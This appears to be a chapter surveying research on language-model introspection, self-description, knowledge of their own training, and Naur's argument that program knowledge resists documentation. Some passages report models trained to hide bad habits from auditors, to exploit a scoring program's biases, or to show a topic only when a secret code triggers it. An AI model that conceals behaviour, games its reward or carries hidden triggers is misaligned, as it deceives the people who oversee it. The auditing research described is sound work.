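*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The studies may disagree largely because they test different things. Models show the clearest advantage on short answers that the network can compute in one pass. The advantage shrinks or disappears for the habits and causes that a developer would want to know about.

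### Planting a concept in the activations

Prediction tests can't show what information a model uses to answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this more directly by changing a model's activations, leaving the text the same, and checking whether the model detected the change. Someone who read only the conversation couldn't know about the change.

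The method needs a direction in the activations that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude's addition, gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average a(other words)

What remains is roughly what is particular to bread. To inject the concept, he added a multiple of this vector to the activations h in the same layer while Claude worked on a different prompt:

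h → h + α × v(bread)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude said that it had noticed something, without having already mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a strong injection makes a model talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

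Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters, it reported something to do with loudness or shouting. When they asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, at most 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and warns that Claude may have invented most of what it says about an injected thought, such as the claim that the thought stands out unnaturally.

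In another experiment, he wrote an out-of-place word into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of that word into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word and to give a reason. Its answer about intention therefore depended on a real earlier state, but the reason was made up. Nisbett and Wilson found much the same combination in people.

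### What else could produce a "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes, and in small models it does. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that an injection pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" almost equally whether the question was about injected thoughts or about a falsehood, with a correlation of 0.999 between the two effects. Lindsey had checked for this in Claude by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and saw no increase in "yes" answers.

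Larger open models fall in between. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, a model that had received an injection was as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it said either of these, so a tendency to say yes explains part of the result but probably not all of it.

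They also found that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities. Depending on the layer, Qwen noticed up to 53.9% of injections but never named more than 13.9% correctly. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses, which should have resembled the injected concept if Qwen had some sense of the content. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it noticed about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, particularly with injections in later layers. It seems that Qwen has direct access to the fact that something is unusual but has to guess what it is, and that the injection pushes it towards the right word as it writes.

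Even the sense of something unusual may not be specific to internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well on the original task, often reported this as an injected thought too. When asked to choose whether the text, its internal state or neither had been altered, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference and mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general mechanism for detecting anomalies would produce all of these results.

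In the same paper, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that had seemed to show models monitoring their activations. Ji-An's group gave a model sentences labeled by which side of a chosen direction its own activations had fallen on. After enough examples, the model could label new sentences. But the group had found the direction by separating descriptions of immoral acts from descriptions of harmless ones, so the model could get the label right by judging the act. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction, so that it was still a real direction in the activations but no longer had a moral meaning. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the most common label. In another version, which used the main directions of variation in the activations, a simple classifier given only the input did about as well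 as the model.

Given these controls, Ji-An and colleagues' results no longer support introspection. The controls are less convincing as evidence that models can't monitor their activations at all, because later parts of the network may not use an arbitrary direction.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access, even where it exists, isn't enough for introspection, because everything a network does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive gets the label from its internal state, but that doesn't count as introspection. They want evidence of a second process that is about the first, such as the one that produces the label, and can fail separately from it.

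### How a model notices an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how injected concepts are detected inside Gemma 3 27B. A group of late features, which the researchers call gates, pushes the answer towards "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a change in a particular direction, and these turn the gates down. When the researchers reset the top gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The results also don't all fit a simple push towards "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both a change in one direction and the exact opposite change, whereas a single "yes" direction could produce only one of these.

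The ability to detect injections depends on how developers train a model to answer. Before such training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released intermediate versions, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide this ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests. At a moderate injection strength, Gemma then detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Low success rates may therefore partly reflect training that makes models less likely to report inner states.

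Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to meet the earlier objections. The model sees ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help the model pick the right label. Zou and colleagues first selected the concepts and injection strengths that worked best. Averaged over six labelling schemes, three models picked the right label in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Without an injection, the models correctly said "none" in 63% to 89% of trials, although Llama 3.1 8B managed only 13% when the labels were digits in random order.

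They then looked for the components of the attention layers, called heads, that were responsible. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers made the later heads attend to a different token, that token usually became the most common answer.

So the altered state can affect the report without going through the text. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the anomaly in this way, while Singh and colleagues would still require the second process. For anyone who wants to improve a model, how much information about the state reaches the report matters more than whether this counts as introspection.

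### What the access covers

On present evidence, models have little privileged access to their own states, and an outsider with the right tools can often learn more about them. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. They gave the same task to a simple classifier that read the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end, the classifier had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from a few hundred labelled examples while the model had none. The model's score also depended heavily on where the change was made, falling to 37.7% when it was made seven layers in. The classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of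 the time even in a network with random weights, so the trace that a model has to report can exist before the model has learned anything.

Whether a model passes a test of privileged access therefore depends on which outsider it is compared with. The model can sometimes detect an injection that a user in a chat can't, but a developer with access to the network's internals can detect it with a classifier that needs little compute. An AI system working on its own design would presumably have the developer's tools.

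Other states hardly show up in models' reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into models. The state changed their behaviour and remained readable in the activations where the answer forms, and models could learn to name it without error. Yet when the researchers asked about it in various ways, models reported it more often than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

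None of these experiments tests whether a model knows how its weights produce its behaviour. Naphade and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge of what it will do from its knowledge of its parameters and circuits. Introspect-Bench covers only the first kind, and they describe the second as very limited even in large models.

Knowing which change to training would help is harder still. In the case of Gemma's mistake about randomNum, better access to its own states might let Gemma report that it was unsure of the range, or even that the names "max" and "min" had influenced it. A developer could use either report to choose new training examples, but would still need to know whether a thousand examples of functions with misleading names would fix the mistake, and whether they would make the model worse at something else. Training can change more than its target. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned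 models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour shifted, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. The effect of future training is not a state of the model, so Gemma could not find it by examining its present activations. It would have to predict the effect from what it knows about training in general, or train a copy and measure the result, as a human researcher would.

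## What models can report about their features, weight changes and training

A model that can't describe its own workings when asked may still be able to learn how. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about a network's internals, using existing interpretability tools to get the correct answers. They compared a model trained to explain itself with other models trained to explain that same model. Answering such questions is closer to knowing a design than noticing an injected concept is, because the answers are about what the parts of the network do.

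### How a model learns to describe its features

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta whose 8 billion weights stayed fixed throughout. Each explainer was a separate model. One began as a copy of the target, so "explaining itself" here means that a retrained copy explains the original.

Some of the questions were about what kind of text activates a given feature. A separate network had already broken Llama's activations down into about 131,000 features per layer. Neuronpedia, a public website, supplied short descriptions, generated by language models, of what activates each feature.

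The explainer also had to predict how changing an activation would affect the target's answer. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", copied activations from the Rome run into the Paris run, and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They also gave the target hints like those in the tests of written reasoning, and asked the explainer whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what.

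A question about a feature has to include the feature, although a language model's input normally consists of tokens. The model's first step turns each token into a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature, as a direction in the activations, is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers could therefore write a question such as "What does ... mean at layer 12?" and put the feature's numbers where a word's numbers would normally go. The 70-billion-weight Llama uses lists of 8,192 numbers, so for this explainer they added a matrix Π that translates a feature v into the larger format:

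input = Π × v

The explainer learned Π during its training. In one version, the researchers trained Π beforehand so that the small model's translated activations resembled the large model's activations for the same text.

An AI judge then compared the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 new features with Neuronpedia's. The researchers also tested full activations, each the network's whole state at one token. These have no reference description, so another model used the explainer's description to predict how strongly the activation's direction would respond to each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real responses. Both scores are out of 100, but they measure different things.

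| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features (judge's score) | Full activations (correlation) | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Π trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Π random at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | Not reported |
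| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | No explainer |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | Same model |

Llama described its own features better than Qwen did, and better than the 70B Llama, which is almost nine times its size. But closely related models did just as well. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0, which is not significantly different from Llama's 76.2. The advantage therefore seems to come from representing things in a similar way, so that the explainer receives the features in a format it already uses, rather than from being the same model. The 70B model's results fit this account, since its score rose by about 10 points when Π gave it a better translation of the features. Qwen didn't receive a better translation, so some of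 its deficit may also be a translation problem.

The gaps are wider on full activations. When feature descriptions are also scored by correlation, Llama leads Qwen by 4.5 points on features and 28.6 on full activations. The explainers were trained only on features, so the test on full activations shows how far they had learned to read activations in general. Even with the better translation, the 70B model was well behind, apparently because one matrix per layer can't convert everything from one model's format to another's.

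General skills evidently matter as well as similarity, and a related model with better skills can explain a model's features better than the model itself can. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the model scored 43.5 on its own features, while the version that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 on Gemma's features.

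Most of the ability to describe features comes from the training. Without it, Llama did much worse than a method that looks up the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. On full activations, however, Llama scored 43.3 without this training, higher than both Qwen and the 70B model scored after it. Llama's score is inflated because the researchers inserted each activation at five different strengths and kept the best result. Still, it suggests that Llama can describe some of its own activations without this training.

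The explainer learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions, which came from outside the model, but their quality doesn't set a strict upper limit on its accuracy. On the correlation measure for features, the explainer scored 45.1, slightly above the descriptions' 43.3. The researchers also examined 100 of the explainer's answers that the judge had scored zero. They attributed only about 27 of the zeros to the explainer and more than 40 to poor reference descriptions. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The reference described it as technical terms about computation, whereas the explainer correctly described it as phrases that express a contrast.

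A model also needs fewer examples to learn about itself. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own, much lower final score. This could matter because each reference description takes computing power to produce.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Qwen3-8B was the main target for the questions about changed activations and hints. After training, it predicted the exact result of changing an activation in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same examples and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. On hints, trained Qwen scored 83.4%, trained Llama 58.1% and untrained Qwen 8.9%. Removing the hint changed the answer in about two thirds of the test questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%. When Llama was the target, it scored higher than Qwen, 48.6% to 41.7% on changed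 activations and 63.8% to 56.7% on hints.

These results don't show that Qwen was reading its activations. When the researchers trained it without the copied activation, it still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with the activation. The text of the question was enough for most of the score. Qwen's advantage may come largely from knowing how it tends to answer, as in the earlier experiments on self-prediction. Anyone who can run Qwen can also test the effect of a hint by removing it.

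Barez and colleagues report that other researchers who train explainers usually start from a copy of the target, because that tends to work better. But they also cite a study in which AI agents with tools that read activations predicted a model's behavior in changed situations no better than agents with only transcripts. Another study they cite found that an explainer could pass standard tests of this kind without access to the target's internals.

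Training a model to describe itself can change what it describes, a problem that Blandfort and Pawar ran into. Developers would also face it if they wanted a model to explain itself while in use. Belinda Li, who led the work on explainers, discusses the problem in her essay *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024; the date is probably a misprint, since the essay cites later papers). Developers would have to keep producing new answers during training, or hope that the behaviour doesn't change much. The experiments with Llama and Qwen avoided this by keeping the target fixed.

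### Habits that models can name

Developers often want to know how fine-tuning has changed a model. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without describing it to them, and found that the models could sometimes describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three experiments from that paper on open models.

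One model learned to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain reward. Another learned to write insecure code. Two more played a game in which they had to get someone to say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" When the fine-tuning added extra weights in every layer, the answers matched the model's learned behavior 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code, 72% for the "ring" game and 68% for the "spring" game.

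Far fewer extra weights were enough. Researchers call such a set of extra weights, which leaves the original ones alone, an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A (a constant that scales the addition is left out here):

h = W × x + B × (A × x)

In the smallest version, A is a single row and B is a single column. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this adds 8,192 numbers to the existing 16.8 million. A × x is then one number, so the adapter can only shift the activations along one fixed direction, B, by a varying amount. With an adapter of this size in one layer, the scores were 100% for risk and 85% for code, while the game scores were 66% and 56%.

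Bozoukov and colleagues could replace the adapter with a constant vector, added to the activations regardless of the input. The best vectors scored 100% for risk, 87% for code, and 66% and 61% for the games. This suggests a simple reason why the models could name their habits. The same push towards risk makes the model choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, so it doesn't have to examine its past choices or its weights. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying one in place of the other gave scores of only 10% to 22%, so there is no sign of a general ability to report habits.

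In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make a model broadly harmful, and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and the repaired versions did. A developer could use such a rating as a warning, whether it comes from self-examination or is another effect of the fine-tuning.

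Even with a record of its past behaviour, a model is no better than another model at predicting its own ordinary behaviour, which nobody has deliberately trained into it. Blandfort and Pawar gave models measurements of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in new situations. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28.

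### Describing a change to the weights

Asking a model about its habits is much less effective when those habits appear only under particular conditions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model. Each version brought up a certain topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. The researchers wanted each version to name its topic without seeing the code.

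They trained a second adapter by attaching it to 4,660 of the fine-tuned versions in turn and training it to make each one answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. They then attached it to the 100 remaining versions, whose topics had not been used to train it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers from Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and answers to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. With the adapter, the score was 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

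The comparison with simple questioning is a little unfair to outsiders, because someone who knew the code could put it before each of 20 questions and do about as well as the adapter. But a developer who suspects a hidden habit wouldn't normally know what triggers it.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on invented news stories, about 100 per headline, and taught an adapter to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B. But the news adapter scored only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news. Each adapter was almost useless for the kind of change it had not been trained to report.

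The method failed when the researchers trained adapters to report the three-digit code that triggers the habit instead of the topic. None of the five models they tested got any of the 100 codes right. Yet the weights must contain something that recognises the code, or the habit wouldn't appear at the right time. The model may be like a computer that stores passwords in scrambled form, so it can check a password but can't display it. Goel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they call it partly speculative. If it is correct, a network can use some information about itself that it can't easily report.

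*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of habits, from giving bad fire-safety advice to adding spelling mistakes. With an adapter, the share of new habits that Qwen3 models described correctly rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without one, it stayed below 10% at every size. Even a single vector added in one layer more than doubled the rate, so much of the information seems to be present in the activations before the adapter is trained.

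The researchers also tested an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with bad habits that their makers had trained them to conceal. An AI investigator using the adapter identified 59% of the habits, compared with 53% using the best alternative tool. The adapter worked less well for habits that a model already had when the adapter's training began. For two such habits, 8% and 10% of the answers were correct, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the habits later. An AI system trying to understand its original design, rather than its latest update, would face this same difficulty.

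The reports were often false as well. When the adapter was applied to the original model, before any fine-tuning, many of the habits it reported were habits from its own training that the model did not have. Even true reports could leave out the common cause of the habits. One test model had 52 different habits because its makers had trained it to exploit the biases of a program that scored its answers. Across 100 questions, the adapter revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 when the model was questioned without it. But the adapter never reported that the model was trying to get high scores, so an engineer could use its list to correct 16 habits without learning why the model had them.

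### Side effects that nobody intended

In all of these adapter experiments, researchers chose a habit and checked whether a model could report it, but a developer is more likely to worry about changes that nobody chose. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary customer-service conversations can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. The researchers measured how safely each one responded to 1,523 prompts, compared the results with the original model's, and asked the fine-tuned models how they had changed.

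The models were poor judges of how fine-tuning had changed them. The researchers asked fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a particular area, such as cyberattacks. Only 12.9% of the answers were right, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Training an adapter on other fine-tuned models raised this to 71.6%, and a new design that gave the adapter separate access to the changes in the activations reached 72.6%. But always giving the most common answer was right 64.6% of the time, and a simple classifier that read the activations from outside scored 66.4%.

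The results were even weaker when both the models and the areas of safety were new to the adapter. On Qwen, the new design got 56.3%, against 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. On Gemma3-12B, it got 51.9% against 51.0%. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that accuracy on these questions doesn't establish a clear practical advantage over the classifier. Unlike the classifier, the adapter can also describe what changed, and its descriptions were much better than those from models without an adapter.

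To train the adapters, the researchers first had to run the safety tests on many fine-tuned models. A developer who has done this once could save time by asking later models before testing them in full. Developers would still need to measure side effects, and the method describes a change only after someone has made it.

### What a model knows about its original training

Most of what a model knows about its original training comes from text older than the model, which usually doesn't include its own announcement or technical report. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its reported cut-off (the date when its training data ends) is September 2024, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). The developer can add a few facts later, such as the model's name and maker, by fine-tuning the model or including them in the instructions that precede each conversation.

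Models do not even reliably report when their own training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the date the developer gives, the date the model gives, and an estimate based on breaks in the model's knowledge over time. The method sometimes finds more than one break.

| Model | Release | Cut-off according to the developer | Cut-off according to the model | Latest measured break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
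| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Cohere Command A | March 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | April 2024 |

For both Claude models, the external test came much closer to the developer's cut-off date than the model's own answer. Command A was the exception, with its own answer within about a month of the developer's date. Claude 3 Opus's answer was wrong by at least a year and a half. Such errors probably occur because people keep writing about an event for years, so text about the last months before the cut-off is only a small part of the training data. The data also includes older models' statements about their own cut-offs.

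Models' other knowledge can seem out of date for the same reason. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked versions of the open model OLMo 2 about 18 facts that change regularly, with three phrasings of each question. The training data ran to about 2023, but the models often gave answers that were correct for an earlier year, and that year could vary with the fact and the wording.

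The training cut-off that a developer states isn't always right either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after that date, and that the instructions before a conversation can add later facts. A model can therefore report having no information about a period that its training data partly covers. Only the release date is a safe limit on what information the model has, provided that nobody changes the weights or the instructions afterwards.

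Some models are also wrong about who made them. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, and found that models that named another developer mostly named companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People write about and quote these companies' models the most, so the companies' names are presumably common in every developer's training data.

Newer models tend to be better at identifying themselves, up to a point. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no clear sense of which model they were. The researchers then tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which reason before answering. These models named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but never gave their exact names. This would be expected if they had learned the family's name from text and fine-tuning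 but had little information about their particular version.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that claimed another model's abilities or directed users to another company's documentation. A model that tried to improve itself from memory might likewise start from wrong assumptions about its architecture or training data. An agent with access to its developer's files could look these up, as a newly hired engineer would, but its understanding would then depend on how much the files explain.

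## A compiler handed to a second team, and the limits of documentation

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important knowledge about a program is never recorded in its files. If he was right, an engineer or AI agent with every file can still lack the knowledge needed to change the program well. His main example was a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a computer can run.

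### Group A's compiler

A team that Naur calls group A had written a compiler for one programming language and one type of computer, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a modest extension of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A gave group B the full annotated program text, a lot of further written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

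Group B worked out how to fit the new parts of the language into the compiler and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and that group A had described at length in the documentation. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With their help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

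Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler, without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur doesn't describe any of the patches, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a compiler keeps its operators (+, × and so on) in a table, and a single routine translates whatever is in the table. A programmer could add an operator for powers with just one more line in the table. A newcomer might instead write a separate routine that looks for powers before the main one runs. Both versions translate every program correctly, so testing the output would not show which is better. But with the second version, anyone who later changes how the compiler treats operators has to do it in two places, and after twenty such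 additions the table is of little use.

Naur's second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first team cleared up easily.

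### The theory of a program

Naur called the knowledge that group A had, and group B lacked, the theory of the program. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of something if they can not only do it well but also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. According to Naur, a programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documentation:

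- say which part of the program deals with which part of the world, and what the program leaves out;
- justify why each part is the way it is, although the justification ends sooner or later in the programmer's own judgement about which principles apply;
- respond constructively when someone wants the program to do something new, by seeing which of its existing facilities the new demand resembles.

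Group B could have improved the compiler without the theory, in the sense that its patches would presumably have handled the extended language. But each patch would have made the next change harder. That is a problem for recursive self-improvement, which requires a system that stays improvable over many rounds. An AI that tests each change and keeps whatever raises the score, as in the self-editing experiments of Zhang and Li, would have accepted group B's patches.

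Naur also called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls all changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep producing useful results for years. Its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. But Naur thought that reviving the theory from the documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised giving a new team the original problem and letting it start afresh, which takes less work now that AI agents can rewrite large programs.

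### Could group A have written its theory down?

Naur's argument that nobody could write down a program's theory rests on the third ability. To change a program well, a programmer has to recognise how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no rules or criteria can capture this similarity, just as none can capture what makes two faces, tunes or wines alike.

Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, agreed that programming is theory building but called the claim about documentation unproved. He believed better documentation methods could "communicate everything necessary for the maintenance and modification of programs". Knuth knew a lot about maintenance, and *The Errors of TEX* (Knuth, 1989) includes his log of more than 850 errors and changes over ten years. But he was still available throughout those years, so the log can't show whether strangers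 could have maintained TeX from the documentation.

In *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, the programmer Jimmy Miller answers Knuth's objection with Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Having the theory of a program includes knowing how to change it, so Miller concludes that no text or video could contain the theory.

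This reply shows that a document is not an ability, but Knuth claimed only that documents can give readers what they need to maintain a program. Some people learn to juggle from a book by practising with it, and a programmer who inherits a program can practise too, by changing something and seeing what breaks. Naur conceded that a costly revival might produce a theory different from the original one. If so, a new team can't recover the first team's exact theory, but it may not need that theory to maintain the program.

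The compiler case supports a weaker claim than Naur's. The facilities that group B overlooked were in the documentation, and group A explained its better solutions to group B, so people could put the relevant knowledge into words. Group B had trouble seeing which of the many things it had read applied to the change it wanted to make. Even documentation that describes every facility can't list every future request that each one will suit.

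Even this much rests on anecdotes. Naur's cases came from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs, and he names neither the teams nor the language. No third team worked from the documentation alone for comparison. Group A itself judged the patches to be bad, and one of its members reported on the compiler ten years later. Time pressure or less skilled programmers could also have ruined the structure. Naur had no controlled experiments to support his view, though he complained that advocates of programming methods had none to support theirs.

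Naur's and Miller's arguments don't establish their further claim that only people can have a theory. Neural networks now recognise faces, one of Naur's examples, although nobody has written down the criteria. A language model working on a program is also more like a juggler than a book about juggling, since it can act and answer questions. Whether it has the theory of a particular program depends on how well it explains and changes that program.

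### How documentation decays

Most programmers have worse documentation than Group B had. *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) draws on interviews at 13 sites, observation at a telecommunications company and a survey of 48 software engineers. Of the 45 who answered the question, 68% agreed that documentation is always out of date. Yet 81% agreed that it can be useful anyway, mainly because general descriptions of a design stay true after the details have changed.

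Of the engineers surveyed, 61% rated documentation effective for learning a system but only 35% for maintaining one, which fits Naur's account quite well. Engineers' behaviour suggests an even smaller role for documentation. When Lethbridge and colleagues watched engineers at the telecommunications company, consulting documentation made up 12 of 357 recorded events. The survey was small, though, and its participants volunteered through companies and mailing lists.

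Records of changes to code provide much larger samples. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, analysed 3.3 million sets of changes to 1,500 Java projects. Comments are notes that programmers write inside the code. About 7% of code changes came with a change to the comments on the same function, and 13% with a change to the comments on the larger unit of code around it. Some changes may have affected both, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a change to any comment.

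Many of the other 80% or more didn't affect anything that a comment mentions, but some left a false comment behind. In one project, a programmer corrected a misspelled setting that had stopped a time limit from working, but left the same misspelling in an example of how to use the setting. Programmers can also add explanations late. In 2017, programmers on the database Cassandra added a comment to explain the name of a variable from 2015.

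Documentation kept separate from the code can stay wrong for years. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched the introductory README files and wikis of popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for names, such as those of functions, that had since disappeared from the code. They found at least one outdated name in 28.9% of 918 projects, and 82.3% of the 800 projects examined over their full history had contained one at some time. The outdated names still present had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. Some of the flagged names were false alarms. When Tan and colleagues reported flagged names to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four said the documentation was still right, and seven had not replied.

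Such a check can't detect a false description if every name in it still exists. It also doesn't measure what went wrong for group B, whose documentation seems to have been correct.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent depends on documents more than a new employee does, because it starts each session with no memory of the project and often has nobody to ask. Many developers therefore write instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory for the agent. The files typically explain how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

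Instruction files are mostly right about where things are. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied the method of Tan and colleagues to 356 projects. They found outdated names in 23.0% of the projects, but these made up only 1.27% of the names they could check. In a sample of 50, only 32 were clearly real errors. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in README files. When a change to the code made a mention false, someone corrected it in 61% of cases, most often as part of the same change. These files are young, however. Half of the mentions had less than two months of recorded history, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate the files will be after ten years.

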